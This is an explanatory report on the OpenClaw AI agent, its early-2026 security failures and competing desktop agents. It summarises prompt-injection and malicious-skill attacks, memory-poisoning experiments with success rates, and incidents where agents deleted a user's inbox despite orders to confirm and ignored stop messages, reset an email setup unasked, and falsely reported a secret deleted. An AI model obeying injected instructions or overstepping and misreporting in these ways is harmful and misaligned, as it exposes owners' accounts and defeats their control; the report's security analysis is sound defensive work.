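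Browser control was the second method. OpenClaw could control Chrome through a programming interface that the browser provides, which lets software open a page, read its contents and press its buttons. The agent could fill in a web form without moving the user's pointer. Browser control started as a skill, and Steinberger made it a built-in tool on 27 December.

OpenClaw's control of other programs on the screen was an add-on for the Mac that depended on Peekaboo, a separate program that takes screenshots and operates windows, menus and buttons. OpenClaw's *Peekaboo Bridge in Clawdbot (macOS UI automation broker)* (2026), dated 4 January, was still partly a plan and listed steps to finish. It included an option for Peekaboo to use permissions that a user had already granted to Anthropic's Claude desktop app. OpenClaw's *Peekaboo Bridge (macOS UI automation)* (2026) shows that by 31 January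 users could turn on the connection to Peekaboo in the OpenClaw Mac app's settings.

Peekaboo also worked differently from Anthropic's method. To press "Save" in an accounting program, for example, an agent first used Peekaboo to capture the window. Peekaboo returned a screenshot and a list of the items on it, each with a short label, such as B1 for the "Save" button. The agent then sent a command to click B1. With Claude's computer use, the model had to work out the button's position in pixels and could get it wrong. The labels avoided that problem as long as the program reported its buttons to macOS.

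OpenClaw's January 2026 documentation mentions only Peekaboo as a way to control the desktop. The May 2026 page can give a wrong impression of this period because it also lists two separate options, the computer-use feature of OpenAI's Codex and a driver from a company called TryCua. Set-up for the Codex route arrived with a version dated 29 April, according to the release notes copied in changelogs-info's *OpenClaw* (2026), more than a month after Anthropic's Mac release.

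The two products were therefore less alike in March than the headlines suggested. Both let a person use a phone to assign work to a computer at home. But the main novelty of Anthropic's release was that it could operate ordinary Mac programs by sight, which OpenClaw did only with an optional extra. Anthropic had been working on that ability since 2024.

### What users valued

People praised OpenClaw mostly for its convenience and initiative. Scientific American reported that users had it book and check in for flights, as well as do the usual email and calendar work. Federico Viticci, editor of the Apple news site MacStories, called his installation the "most fun and productive experience" he had had with AI in a while.

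The Hugging Face researcher gave a more detailed account of installing OpenClaw on a Jetson, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robotics, and telling the agent to set itself up. The agent searched forums for a way to get the machine-learning software running, found that the machine had too little storage and recommended drives to buy. After the researcher plugged one in, the agent prepared it for use. The agent could not replace its own operating system, so the researcher did that by hand with an old laptop.

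Later the researcher asked for a cheaper way to transcribe voice messages, which the agent had been sending to OpenAI. The agent installed a speech model on the Jetson, wrote a small program around it, tested it and used it from then on. The researcher also valued the morning briefing, the twice-weekly work reminders, and being told when a task was a bad idea. Claude Code could do much of this too, but the researcher thought its expert users had to constantly adjust settings, while OpenClaw improved through ordinary conversation.

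These reports come from enthusiasts, and people who gave up after an hour were less likely to write one. They are still useful for the comparison because nothing on the researcher's list needed control of the screen. PageLines, a company that argues for running OpenClaw in the cloud, went further in *OpenClaw Mac Mini vs Cloud*, claiming that most buyers try screen control for a day and never use it again. It offered no figures and had a commercial reason to make the claim.

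Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that OpenClaw felt newer than it was. This seems true of its parts. Timers, chat bots and programs that run commands are all old, and Claude Code had combined a strong model with the ability to run commands a year earlier. Steinberger's contribution was to put these parts together in one free program that stayed on, kept notes and could message its owner without being prompted.

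The main complaint was cost. The researcher spent over $400 on Claude in one week. They paid by the token because they understood that Anthropic would ban anyone who ran OpenClaw on a subscription. At that rate a month would cost about $1,700, more than eight times the price of Anthropic's most expensive Max plan. Each new session began with a lot of text about the agent's memories, character and tools, and the agent often started several helpers at once. Some users had lost $20 overnight to a badly configured heartbeat.

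### Why people bought Mac minis

Many early users ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, and some bought one just for this, though the program did not require it. Zilliz's *Does OpenClaw(Moltbot/Clawdbot) require a Mac Mini?* traced the belief that it did to early demonstrations in which developers used Mac minis as home servers, and explained that a laptop, a cheap single-board computer or a rented server would also work. Most users did not need the Mac mini's processing power, since the language model usually ran on its developer's servers. OpenClaw itself used only two or three gigabytes of memory.

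A Mac mini was practical because the gateway has to stay on. If it runs on a laptop, the agent stops answering when the owner closes the lid. A Mac mini is quiet and uses less than 10 watts when idle, which costs at most about $15 a year at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cheapest model cost $500 to $600. A rented server would also stay on, but it could not run Peekaboo or send messages through iMessage, which Apple allows only on its own devices. The Mac version of OpenClaw was also the most polished, because Steinberger had developed it on a Mac.

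Other buyers wanted to keep the agent away from their main computer. The Hugging Face researcher chose the Jetson partly for this reason, describing themselves as "sane enough not to install it on my work laptop". On a second machine, a mistaken command can delete only what is on that machine, which is roughly the protection the virtual machine provides for Cowork. A second machine does not protect the accounts the owner connects, such as email, so prompt injection remains a danger.

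## January to March 2026: OpenClaw's security failures

Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, noted that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. Anyone who took control of the agent also gained access to the accounts its owner had connected to it.

An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. Willison had named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, five months before OpenClaw's first version. A typical OpenClaw installation met all three conditions, and the model that read a stranger's email also chose which commands to run. Skills added to the risk because they came from strangers too. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a skill had the same authority as the agent, so a malicious one could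 act through every account the agent was logged in to.

OpenClaw also ran day and night, so even a small error rate could add up to a high chance of failure. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent that fails one task in 20 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of failing at least once in 50 tasks.

OpenClaw's security failures in early 2026 had five causes: installations left open to the internet, flaws in its code, malicious skills, prompt injection, and agents that went beyond their owners' wishes with no attacker involved. An update can fix flaws in the code but not a carelessly configured server or a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

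### Control panels open to the internet

An OpenClaw owner can manage the gateway through a web page called the control panel. On 25 January a security researcher reported finding hundreds of these panels on the public internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogs methods of attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defenses for a living, said publicly that an intruder could use a badly configured panel to read every password and key the agent used, read months of private messages, and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

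Companies that scan the internet soon found many more. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 panels on 31 January by searching for the page title. Most of these could be reached from the internet but still required a secret code to enter. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* counted 40,214 in a search that also looked for OpenClaw's icon, and estimated that attackers could take over about 15,200 of the machines.

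SecurityScorecard's numbers are rough. Its post lists 42,900 internet addresses with exposed panels but links 53,300 exposed installations to past breaches. One of its searches produced over 40,000 matches but only 4,574 distinct addresses whose network it could identify. The three companies' scans make it plausible that tens of thousands of installations were reachable, but they do not show how many intruders got in.

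The companies also disagreed about whether OpenClaw's default settings were to blame. SecurityScorecard wrote that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet by default. Censys wrote that the default allowed only local connections, and that the documentation told people with remote servers to use an encrypted tunnel. SecurityScorecard found the panels concentrated at a few large hosting companies and suspected that people were copying the same insecure setup. Such copying would explain the numbers whatever the default was, because people who rent servers have to reach the panel remotely, and opening it to everyone is the easiest way.

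The count kept rising. Jeremy Turner, who runs threat research at SecurityScorecard, said in the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that exposure to a flaw usually falls after the first scan as owners install updates, but that new OpenClaw users were arriving too fast for this to happen.

### A flaw in the control panel

Even a private panel could be attacked in January. On 1 February the security company depthfirst published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), which described how one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the agent. According to *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a database kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the panel connected to an address contained in the link without asking and sent along the owner's secret code. The entry rates the flaw 8.8 out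 of 10 for severity.

The attacker could use the code to turn off OpenClaw's safety controls and run any command on the machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) warned that the attack worked even on installations that accepted no outside connections, because the owner's browser made the connection.

Steinberger had already fixed the bug in a version released on 30 January, two days before depthfirst's post, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). That version also fixed two other serious flaws, one in the Mac app and one that let programs escape from the Docker sandbox. But owners had to install the update. Of the 23,505 panels whose titles SecurityScorecard could read, 78% still had the name Clawdbot or Moltbot, which suggests that most were running versions from before the fix.

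### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users share skills on a public site called ClawHub, where in January almost anyone could publish. One skill, called rankaj, was supposed to report the weather, but it also read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

The security company Koi (2026) found rankaj when it audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February. It judged 341 of them (11.9%) malicious, which is the origin of the often-repeated claim that 12% of the marketplace was malicious. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to what looked like a single campaign. The instructions in these skills typically told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the skills were presented as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube downloaders. Koi's post is narrated by an OpenClaw agent belonging to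 the researcher Oren Yomtov, but Yomtov checked every finding.

The 12% is a share of listings and does not measure how many people installed a malicious skill. One group can raise it quickly by uploading the same trick under hundreds of names. It was also out of date within two weeks, because by 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, while the share had fallen to about 7.7%.

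Other counts differed because they measured different things. Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analyzed, according to Unit 42. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) cited an audit by the security company Snyk in which 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7.1%, exposed passwords or keys to the model. Many of these exposures were probably careless mistakes rather than attacks.

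Chang, Narajala and Habler, security researchers at Cisco, ran a single skill, "What Would Elon Do?", on OpenClaw and examined it with a scanner they had built. The scanner found nine problems, two of them critical and five of high severity. The skill told the agent to send data silently to the skill author's server, and used prompt injection to make it do so without asking. Someone had inflated the skill's ranking to make it appear the most popular on the site. In their post, Chang and colleagues concluded that "OpenClaw fails decisively". The test shows that OpenClaw would run such a skill, but the nine problems are faults in the skill, and one example can't show how often OpenClaw fails. Cisco also used the post to announce its scanner.

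In spring 2026, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The OpenClaw Phenomenon* advised business leaders to use Anthropic's Dispatch instead of OpenClaw. In support, it cited Koi's 12% figure, which was out of date by then, and a later SecurityScorecard count of 135,000 exposed installations. It said all of these installations were leaking keys, but SecurityScorecard's scans had shown only that they were reachable.

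### Prompt injection

The prompt injection with the widest known effect that winter targeted Anthropic's model Claude, not OpenClaw. On 28 January an attacker filed a bug report with Cline, an AI coding assistant, and put an instruction in the report's title. Cline's developers were using a Claude session to sort bug reports, and Claude followed the instruction. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, as Krebs on Security reported.

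The best evidence about attacks on OpenClaw itself comes from experiments. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) asked OpenClaw to summarize a file containing a hidden instruction to send the computer's settings, which can include passwords, to an attacker. OpenClaw followed the instruction when it ran on Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2. It refused on Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max, and its behavior varied on GPT 5.3 Codex.

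This was one of 47 hostile scenarios, of which OpenClaw blocked 83.0% with Claude and 17.0% with DeepSeek. The harness was the same each time, so most of the difference came from the owner's choice of model. Shan and colleagues then added a check that held risky commands until a person approved them. The check raised the share blocked from 48.9% to 65.9% with GPT 5.3 Codex and to 91.5% with Claude, but the other four models gained less than five percentage points. Some scenarios were strict; one failed the agent for reading a system log outside its working folder when asked to, which many owners would want it to do.

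*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found a lower failure rate for OpenClaw, with 19.42% of attacks succeeding. Among five products derived from OpenClaw, the rate ranged from 16.02% for MaxClaw to 54.85% for QClaw. Attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded much more often than attempts to extract data or cause damage.

An attacker can do more if the agent remembers the attack. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April on a Mac mini with working connections to Gmail and Stripe, a payment service. The researchers attempted 12 kinds of harm, such as issuing an unauthorized refund, leaking personal data or deleting files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the action without first asking for confirmation. They checked the result outside the agent, for instance by seeing whether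 Stripe had issued the refund.

They first made each request with no preparation. In other runs, they planted something in the agent's stored files, such as a false note that a certain kind of refund was routine, and made the request later, usually in a new session. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No preparation | Malicious skill | False memory | Altered identity or rules |
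|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 57.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 33.1 |

The researchers sent their messages over Telegram, as an owner would. Their figures therefore show what can happen once an attacker can reach the agent, not how often attackers manage to reach it.

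Wang and colleagues also tried several defenses. A safety checklist that the agent completed before acting cut the success rate of false memories against Sonnet 4.5 from 89.2% to 17.5%. It did much less against malicious skills, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a skill can contain a script that runs without the model reading it. Telling the agent to wait for approval before changing its own files reduced the share of planted entries it accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%. But this also stopped most legitimate updates, so the agent would lose most of its ability to learn from conversation. Every model saved all legitimate updates without this protection, and none saved more than 13.2% with it.

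Outsiders can sometimes get private data from an OpenClaw agent by asking for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and let 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent, running on Kimi K2.5, refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number, bank account and medical details.

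The study set out to find failures and did not estimate how common they are. A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) had less success in an informal test on strangers' agents. The researcher posted requests on Moltbook to see whether agents there would reveal information or run a command, and had "minimal success", though some did reveal information.

### Agents that went too far

Summer Yue, who leads safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. In February it began deleting her inbox anyway, Krebs on Security reported. It ignored the messages she sent from her phone ordering it to stop, and she had to run to her Mac mini to end it. No attacker was involved. Her instruction to ask first was only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the harness blocked deletions she hadn't confirmed. That same month Jack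 Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his agent had made him a dating profile and was screening possible matches without his direction.

Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in their February audit, which tested OpenClaw, running on the MiniMax M2.1 model, in 34 cases. An automated judge and human reviewers rated 58.9% of the runs safe. OpenClaw passed every case that tested whether it would invent facts, but failed every case with an ambiguous instruction. In one, a user in a hurry asked it to delete "the large files that are causing lag" from a folder that could hold important backups as well as junk. In such cases, the agent guessed what the user meant and made sweeping deletions or overwrote settings instead of asking for clarification.

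Those rates are imprecise because the 34 cases are spread over six categories, an average of fewer than six each. They also come from a single model, and Shan and colleagues' results suggest that another model could have done much better or worse.

Shapira and colleagues recorded an agent overreacting to a request to delete one email. A researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked the researcher to confirm, and did it. The owner had to reinstall the email software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

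### The project's reply

In January, TechCrunch reported that an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow had warned on the project's Discord server that the agent was "far too dangerous" for people who could not use a command line. The developers acknowledged in the documentation that no setup was "perfectly secure". According to a summary by Hu and colleagues, they advised owners to use a sandbox, allow only the tools they needed, keep web browsing off unless necessary and leave passwords out of prompts.

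The project also made changes quickly. Besides the January fixes, Steinberger added a way for users to report suspicious skills on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink (2026). By 6 February the project had partnered with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, though such checks are better at catching malicious programs than malicious instructions written in ordinary language.

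The warnings reflected the view that whoever runs the agent must set its limits. There is a reasonable case for this, since OpenClaw is free software that runs on the owner's machine, and only the owner knows which accounts it should access. The security company Trend Micro also considered the risks inherent to this kind of assistant rather than specific to OpenClaw, and the Cline attack supports that.

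But the view suits experts, and by March people in Beijing were queuing for help installing OpenClaw. Someone who can't install it is unlikely to configure a sandbox. James Wilson, technology editor of the security program Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't use such agents without isolating them first, and that he thought many people were running them on their laptops without doing so. Yue's experience shows that even a specialist can rely on a limit that fails. A safer default would have protected more people than another warning, but OpenClaw's sandbox was optional. Chang and colleagues made this criticism, writing that security was "an option, but it is not built in".

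This created an opportunity for a company that would set the limits itself. Anthropic had already set some with Cowork's virtual machine, released about two weeks before the first reports of exposed OpenClaw panels.

### Institutions respond

MITRE published its investigation on 9 February and classified the OpenClaw incidents in its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Techzine reported that the Belgian Center for Cybersecurity had warned about the three software flaws. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, likened OpenClaw to a virus that month. Some companies tried to make OpenClaw safer to use. In late March, Cisco announced DefenseClaw, a free program for controlling what an OpenClaw agent may do. Cisco built it on the same Nvidia sandbox software as Nvidia's NemoClaw.

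The strongest official reaction came from China. On 11 March, news outlets reported that the authorities were moving to stop government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. Officials were worried about data leaks, unauthorized deletion of data and OpenClaw's energy use. China had 37% of the exposed installations in SecurityScorecard's count. The restrictions did not apply to the general public, and several local governments were meanwhile announcing support for businesses built on OpenClaw. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai had already announced services based on it.

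## February to 22 March 2026: rival companies ship desktop agents

Between 25 February and 19 March 2026, Anthropic, Perplexity, Manus and Nvidia each released or announced software that let an agent work on a customer's own computer. Nvidia built its product on OpenClaw, while the other three had their own agents.

| Date | Company | Event | Where the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Anthropic | Purchase of Vercept, a start-up with a screen-control agent | – |
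| 25 February | Anthropic | Scheduled tasks in Cowork | The user's computer |
| 25 February | Perplexity | Computer | Perplexity's servers |
| 11 March | Perplexity | Personal Computer (announced, with a waiting list) | Perplexity's servers, linked to the user's Mac mini |
| 16 March | Manus | My Computer | Manus's servers, linked to the user's Mac or Windows PC |
| 16 March | Nvidia | NemoClaw (early preview) | The user's computer, a company's servers or a cloud service |
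| 17 March | Anthropic | Dispatch | The user's computer, with tasks sent from a phone |
| 19 March | Anthropic | Channels | The user's computer, with messages from a chat app |

### Vercept and scheduled tasks

Anthropic (2026) announced on 25 February that it had bought Vercept to improve Claude's computer use. Vercept's technology read and operated ordinary programs from screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes*, and the start-up already had its own desktop agent, Vy. Co-founders Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick joined Anthropic with their team, and Vy was to shut down within weeks. Neither company disclosed the price.

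Anthropic said computer use would let Claude solve problems "impossible with code alone". OpenClaw did most of its work with commands and scripts, so Anthropic was investing in the method OpenClaw relied on least. The Mac release followed 26 days later, too soon for the newly acquired team to have built the feature, though they may have helped finish it. Buying a company usually takes weeks of negotiation, so Anthropic had probably decided to spend more on computer use before OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February.

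On the same day, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork. A user could ask once for a summary of new email every morning or a report every Friday, and Claude would start the work by itself each time. OpenClaw had offered scheduled jobs since 27 December. According to Anthropic's release notes, its Chrome extension had gained recurring tasks earlier, on 24 November 2025, the day Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw.

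### Perplexity and Manus

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched an agent called Computer on 25 February. It could work on research, writing or coding for hours or even months. It ran on Perplexity's servers, so a mistake could not damage the customer's machine. It used different companies' models for different parts of a job. At first only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it. Fortune (2026) wrote that it sounded like "an OpenClaw for everyone else".

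That description fits Computer's audience better than its origin. *Perplexity Computer Unveiled* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said the team had worked on Computer for two months. This puts the start in late December, when OpenClaw was a month old and few people had heard of it. Perplexity could still have changed its plans after OpenClaw became famous in late January, and Srinivas had no reason to acknowledge a free competitor's influence.

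OpenClaw's influence is easier to see in Personal Computer, which Perplexity announced on 11 March at its first developer conference. It was meant to run day and night on the customer's own Mac mini, the machine OpenClaw's users had been buying for the same purpose. According to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026), it linked that machine to Perplexity's cloud agent. It would ask for approval before sensitive actions, keep a record of every session and include a switch to stop the agent at once. 9to5Mac's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini* described the original Computer as Perplexity's version of the OpenClaw idea and Personal Computer as a step further. Perplexity offered access only through a waiting list for Max subscribers, who paid $200 a month, according to Ground News' *Perplexity’s Personal Computer*.

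Manus, which Meta then owned, released My Computer for macOS and Windows on 16 March. Its agent had previously worked only in the cloud. The desktop app let it run terminal commands on the user's machine, for example to sort a florist's photographs into folders or rename an accountant's invoices. Manus said in *Introducing My Computer* that an employee had used the agent to build a Mac app for live translation and subtitles in 20 minutes without writing any code by hand.

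My Computer asked the user to approve each terminal command, either once or permanently. Choosing "Always Allow" removed the check but saved time, which gave users a reason to choose it for tasks such as sorting thousands of files. Manus could also combine work on the user's computer with work in the cloud. If a user away from home needed a contract, the agent could find the file on the home computer and send it through the Gmail account connected to Manus in the cloud.

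The Next Web's *Meta’s Manus AI agent arrives on your desktop to take on OpenClaw* (2026) presented the release as a challenge to OpenClaw. Manus's post does not mention OpenClaw, though it suggests turning an idle Mac mini into an assistant that works around the clock, a familiar idea by March. The agent was older than OpenClaw, and Fortune (2025) had described it in March 2025 as a tool that wrote a list of tasks and worked through them one by one. My Computer therefore had separate origins, and OpenClaw may at most have influenced Manus's decision to bring its agent to the desktop and how it advertised the product.

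### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI had also been working on such agents before OpenClaw, so Steinberger joined a company that already had experience with computer use. The same Fortune article reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently released agents that could use a computer to browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. The two companies were also competing for business customers. According to VentureBeat, Reuters reported on 22 March, the day before Anthropic's Mac release, that OpenAI was courting private equity firms in an "enterprise turf war with Anthropic".

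Microsoft chose to work with Anthropic and built its agent for Microsoft 365, Copilot Cowork, on Claude, according to VibeCodeHQ's blog post *Claude Cowork Gets Dispatch* (2026). Meanwhile, Microsoft's security division was working with Nvidia to make its own tools compatible with the software Nvidia had designed to contain OpenClaw.

### Nvidia's keynote and NemoClaw

Nvidia gave OpenClaw its most prominent endorsement at GTC, the company's annual conference in San Jose. In the keynote on 16 March, with Steinberger in the audience, Huang called OpenClaw the most popular open-source project in history and said it had exceeded in weeks what the Linux operating system had done in 30 years. The comparison probably rests on GitHub stars, which are a poor measure of Linux's popularity because Linux runs on a large share of the world's servers.

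Huang's main argument was that OpenClaw is "essentially the operating system of agentic computers", according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), because it manages files and tools, schedules jobs, starts other agents and exchanges messages with its user. An operating system does similar work for ordinary programs. He compared OpenClaw's importance to that of Linux and HTML, the language of web pages, and said every company needed a strategy for it. He also credited Claude Code, and The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026) quoted him as saying that "Claude Code and OpenClaw have sparked the agent inflection point".

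Huang also warned that an agent inside a company's network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, and said "obviously this can't possibly be allowed". His list resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but includes running code instead of exposure to text from strangers. The research firm Gartner had already called OpenClaw "insecure by default".

Nvidia's answer was NemoClaw, a free package that installs OpenClaw with additional protections using a single command. NVIDIA described it as a way to run OpenClaw's "always-on assistants more safely". It has three main parts besides OpenClaw:

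- OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox and enforces rules about which files, networks, passwords and tools it may use.
- A privacy router lets the agent use powerful models in the cloud while keeping sensitive data on the local machine.
- Nvidia's own Nemotron models can run on the customer's hardware, so that the agent need not send its work to another company.

A company could use OpenShell to let an agent read a sales database but block it from sending data outside the company. Such a rule holds even if the model ignores its instructions, as Summer Yue's agent did. But a rule would have protected her emails only if it restricted deletion, because the agent was supposed to manage her inbox.

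Huang told the audience that OpenClaw was "enterprise ready" with OpenShell. But NemoClaw was an early test (alpha) version, not ready for production use, according to ClawSpiral's *NVIDIA Announces NemoClaw Stack for the OpenClaw Community* (2026).

Of these products, only NemoClaw clearly builds on OpenClaw, and Nvidia developed it with Steinberger's help. A later Nvidia page, *Explore and Build Claws*, also offers NemoClaw with two other harnesses, Hermes Agent and LangChain Deep Agents.

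### "Definitely the next ChatGPT"

Huang made his best-known remark about OpenClaw the next day, 17 March, in an interview with Jim Cramer on CNBC's *Mad Money*. Cramer compared OpenClaw to ChatGPT before ChatGPT's success, then suggested, "This could be the next thing." Huang replied, "This is definitely the next ChatGPT," according to CNBC's transcript (2026). A little later he said that OpenClaw was "as big of a deal as ChatGPT, no doubt".

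Some articles place the remark in the keynote, but it does not appear in the keynote's passages on OpenClaw. The confusion may come from Nvidia's transcript, which gives one of those passages the heading "The ChatGPT Moment for Long-Running, Autonomous Agents". In the interview, Huang also said OpenClaw had become open source "a few weeks ago", although Steinberger had published it almost four months earlier.

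The interview shows Nvidia's commercial interest in OpenClaw. When Cramer asked how people could use the agent, Huang recommended a small computer and named Nvidia's DGX Spark, though he added that OpenClaw could also run in the cloud. Asked why Nvidia's shares were stuck at $183, Huang listed OpenClaw among the reasons to expect faster growth. The day before, he had forecast at least $1 trillion in revenue from Nvidia's newest AI chips through 2027, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. He told Cramer that business from new products, including those for agents, would come on top of that.

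Agents that run continuously are good for Nvidia because they use models even when nobody is typing. With its default heartbeat, an OpenClaw agent calls a model 48 times a day even if its owner never writes to it, compared with ten times for a person who asks a chatbot ten questions. In the keynote, Huang imagined giving each Nvidia engineer a yearly allowance of tokens worth about half their base pay. An engineer earning $300,000 would get about $150,000 of model use, much of it on chips like Nvidia's.

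Nvidia would gain whichever agent people chose. Anthropic had begun using Nvidia's chips the year before, and in the keynote Huang also urged everyone to use Perplexity's Computer. His praise of OpenClaw is good evidence that Nvidia expected agents to increase demand for its chips, but weak evidence that OpenClaw would beat Claude.

On 18 March, shares in MiniMax rose more than 22% in Hong Kong and those in Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, rose about 14%, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Both Chinese companies were selling agent tools built on OpenClaw. Huang's remark was probably only part of the cause, because his sales forecast was lifting technology shares across Asia at the same time.

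### Dispatch

Anthropic released Dispatch on 17 March, the day of the interview. Rieseberg announced it as "one persistent conversation with Claude that runs on your computer", according to *Claude Dispatch* (2026). Cowork users could open the conversation on a phone or a desktop computer. Max subscribers got Dispatch first, and Pro subscribers followed over the next two days.

The user installs Claude's desktop and phone apps and pairs them by scanning a QR code. They might then be on a train and need a summary of a spreadsheet on their computer at home.

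1. The user writes the request in the Claude app on the phone, which sends it through Anthropic's servers to the desktop app at home.
2. Claude works on the spreadsheet in Cowork, with the same folders and connectors the user has already set up there.
3. The summary appears in the conversation, and the phone shows a notification. Claude can also send one earlier if it needs permission to continue.

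In this arrangement, whatever Claude reads in the spreadsheet goes to Anthropic's servers, although VibeCodeHQ wrote that "nothing moves to the cloud." What Claude reads also goes there when OpenClaw runs on Claude.

The computer has to stay awake with the Claude app open, the same requirement that had led many OpenClaw users to buy a Mac mini. Unlike an ordinary chat, the conversation never resets. Claude can refer back to earlier tasks, but the user cannot start a separate thread for a new subject, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. Anthropic also warns there that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link could lead to actions on the computer that are hard to undo.

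In February, Anthropic had released Dispatch's predecessor, Remote Control, which let programmers steer a Claude Code session on their computer from a phone. VentureBeat's reporter had found its connection "somewhat flaky". Dispatch extended phone control to people who did not use a terminal. At launch, it could not operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen, but Anthropic added that ability six days later.

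### Channels

Dispatch required Claude's own phone app. Two days after Dispatch, Anthropic released Channels, a Claude Code feature that let users write to Claude from Telegram or Discord, as OpenClaw users already did. It arrived as a research preview in version 2.1.80. *Claude Code Digest* (2026) described the feature on 19 March, though many news reports date it to 20 March.

A channel is a small program that passes outside messages into a running Claude Code session. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software. To set up a Telegram channel, the user creates a bot in Telegram and copies its secret code into Claude Code. The user then restarts Claude Code with channels switched on and sends the bot a message. The bot replies with a pairing code, which the user enters in the terminal to prove that the Telegram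 account is theirs.

From then on, a programmer at lunch can ask in Telegram why a test is failing. The message appears in the session at the office, where Claude already has the project's files open. Claude runs the test, reads the error and answers in Telegram. Other software can send messages too, so an alert from a monitoring service could prompt Claude to investigate before the programmer knows anything is wrong.

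Channels ignores messages from anyone the user has not approved, according to Anthropic's documentation. This keeps strangers from giving Claude orders directly, but it does not stop prompt injection. If Claude needs permission for an action, the session pauses until the user responds. Users can turn off permission requests through a setting that Anthropic labels dangerous and recommends only in trusted environments. Companies on the Team and Enterprise plans have to turn Channels on before employees can use it.

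VentureBeat called Channels an "OpenClaw killer" and said it was easy for less technical people to use "right out of the box", but its own instructions involve creating a bot and typing commands in a terminal. AI YouTuber Matthew Berman said Anthropic had "BUILT OpenClaw". Another user wrote that nobody needed to buy a Mac mini anymore. But Channels receives messages only while a session is open on a running computer, so someone who wanted to reach Claude at any hour still needed a machine that stayed on or a rented server.

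Channels resembles OpenClaw more closely than Dispatch does, because Channels and OpenClaw both let people reach an agent through a chat app they already use. The Decoder was more cautious than VentureBeat about the resemblance, writing that the feature moved Anthropic's tools closer to the excitement around OpenClaw. The timing means little by itself, because some new Claude feature was bound to follow closely on almost any news about OpenClaw. Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, counted 74 Claude releases in the 52 days from 1 February, or about ten a week.

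## 23 March 2026: what Anthropic released and how it works

Anthropic offered computer use to every Pro and Max subscriber with a Mac on the first day, but not to companies on the Team and Enterprise plans. Its Chrome extension had started seven months earlier with 1,000 testers. This time, the label "research preview" referred to how well the feature worked rather than how many people could test it. Anthropic warned in the announcement that "complex tasks sometimes need a second try".

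The announcement is still dated 23 March but now lists Windows as well as macOS, because Anthropic edited it after adding Windows support in April.

Anthropic advertised the feature as needing "no setup". Ryan Donegan, who handles the company's communications, told reporters, "download the app and it uses what's already on your machine", according to VentureBeat. This was nearly true, as users needed no API key or terminal, but they had to turn the feature on in the desktop app's settings. They also have to grant two macOS permissions, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, a guide for Claude Code users. Accessibility lets Claude click and type, and Screen Recording lets it see the screen.

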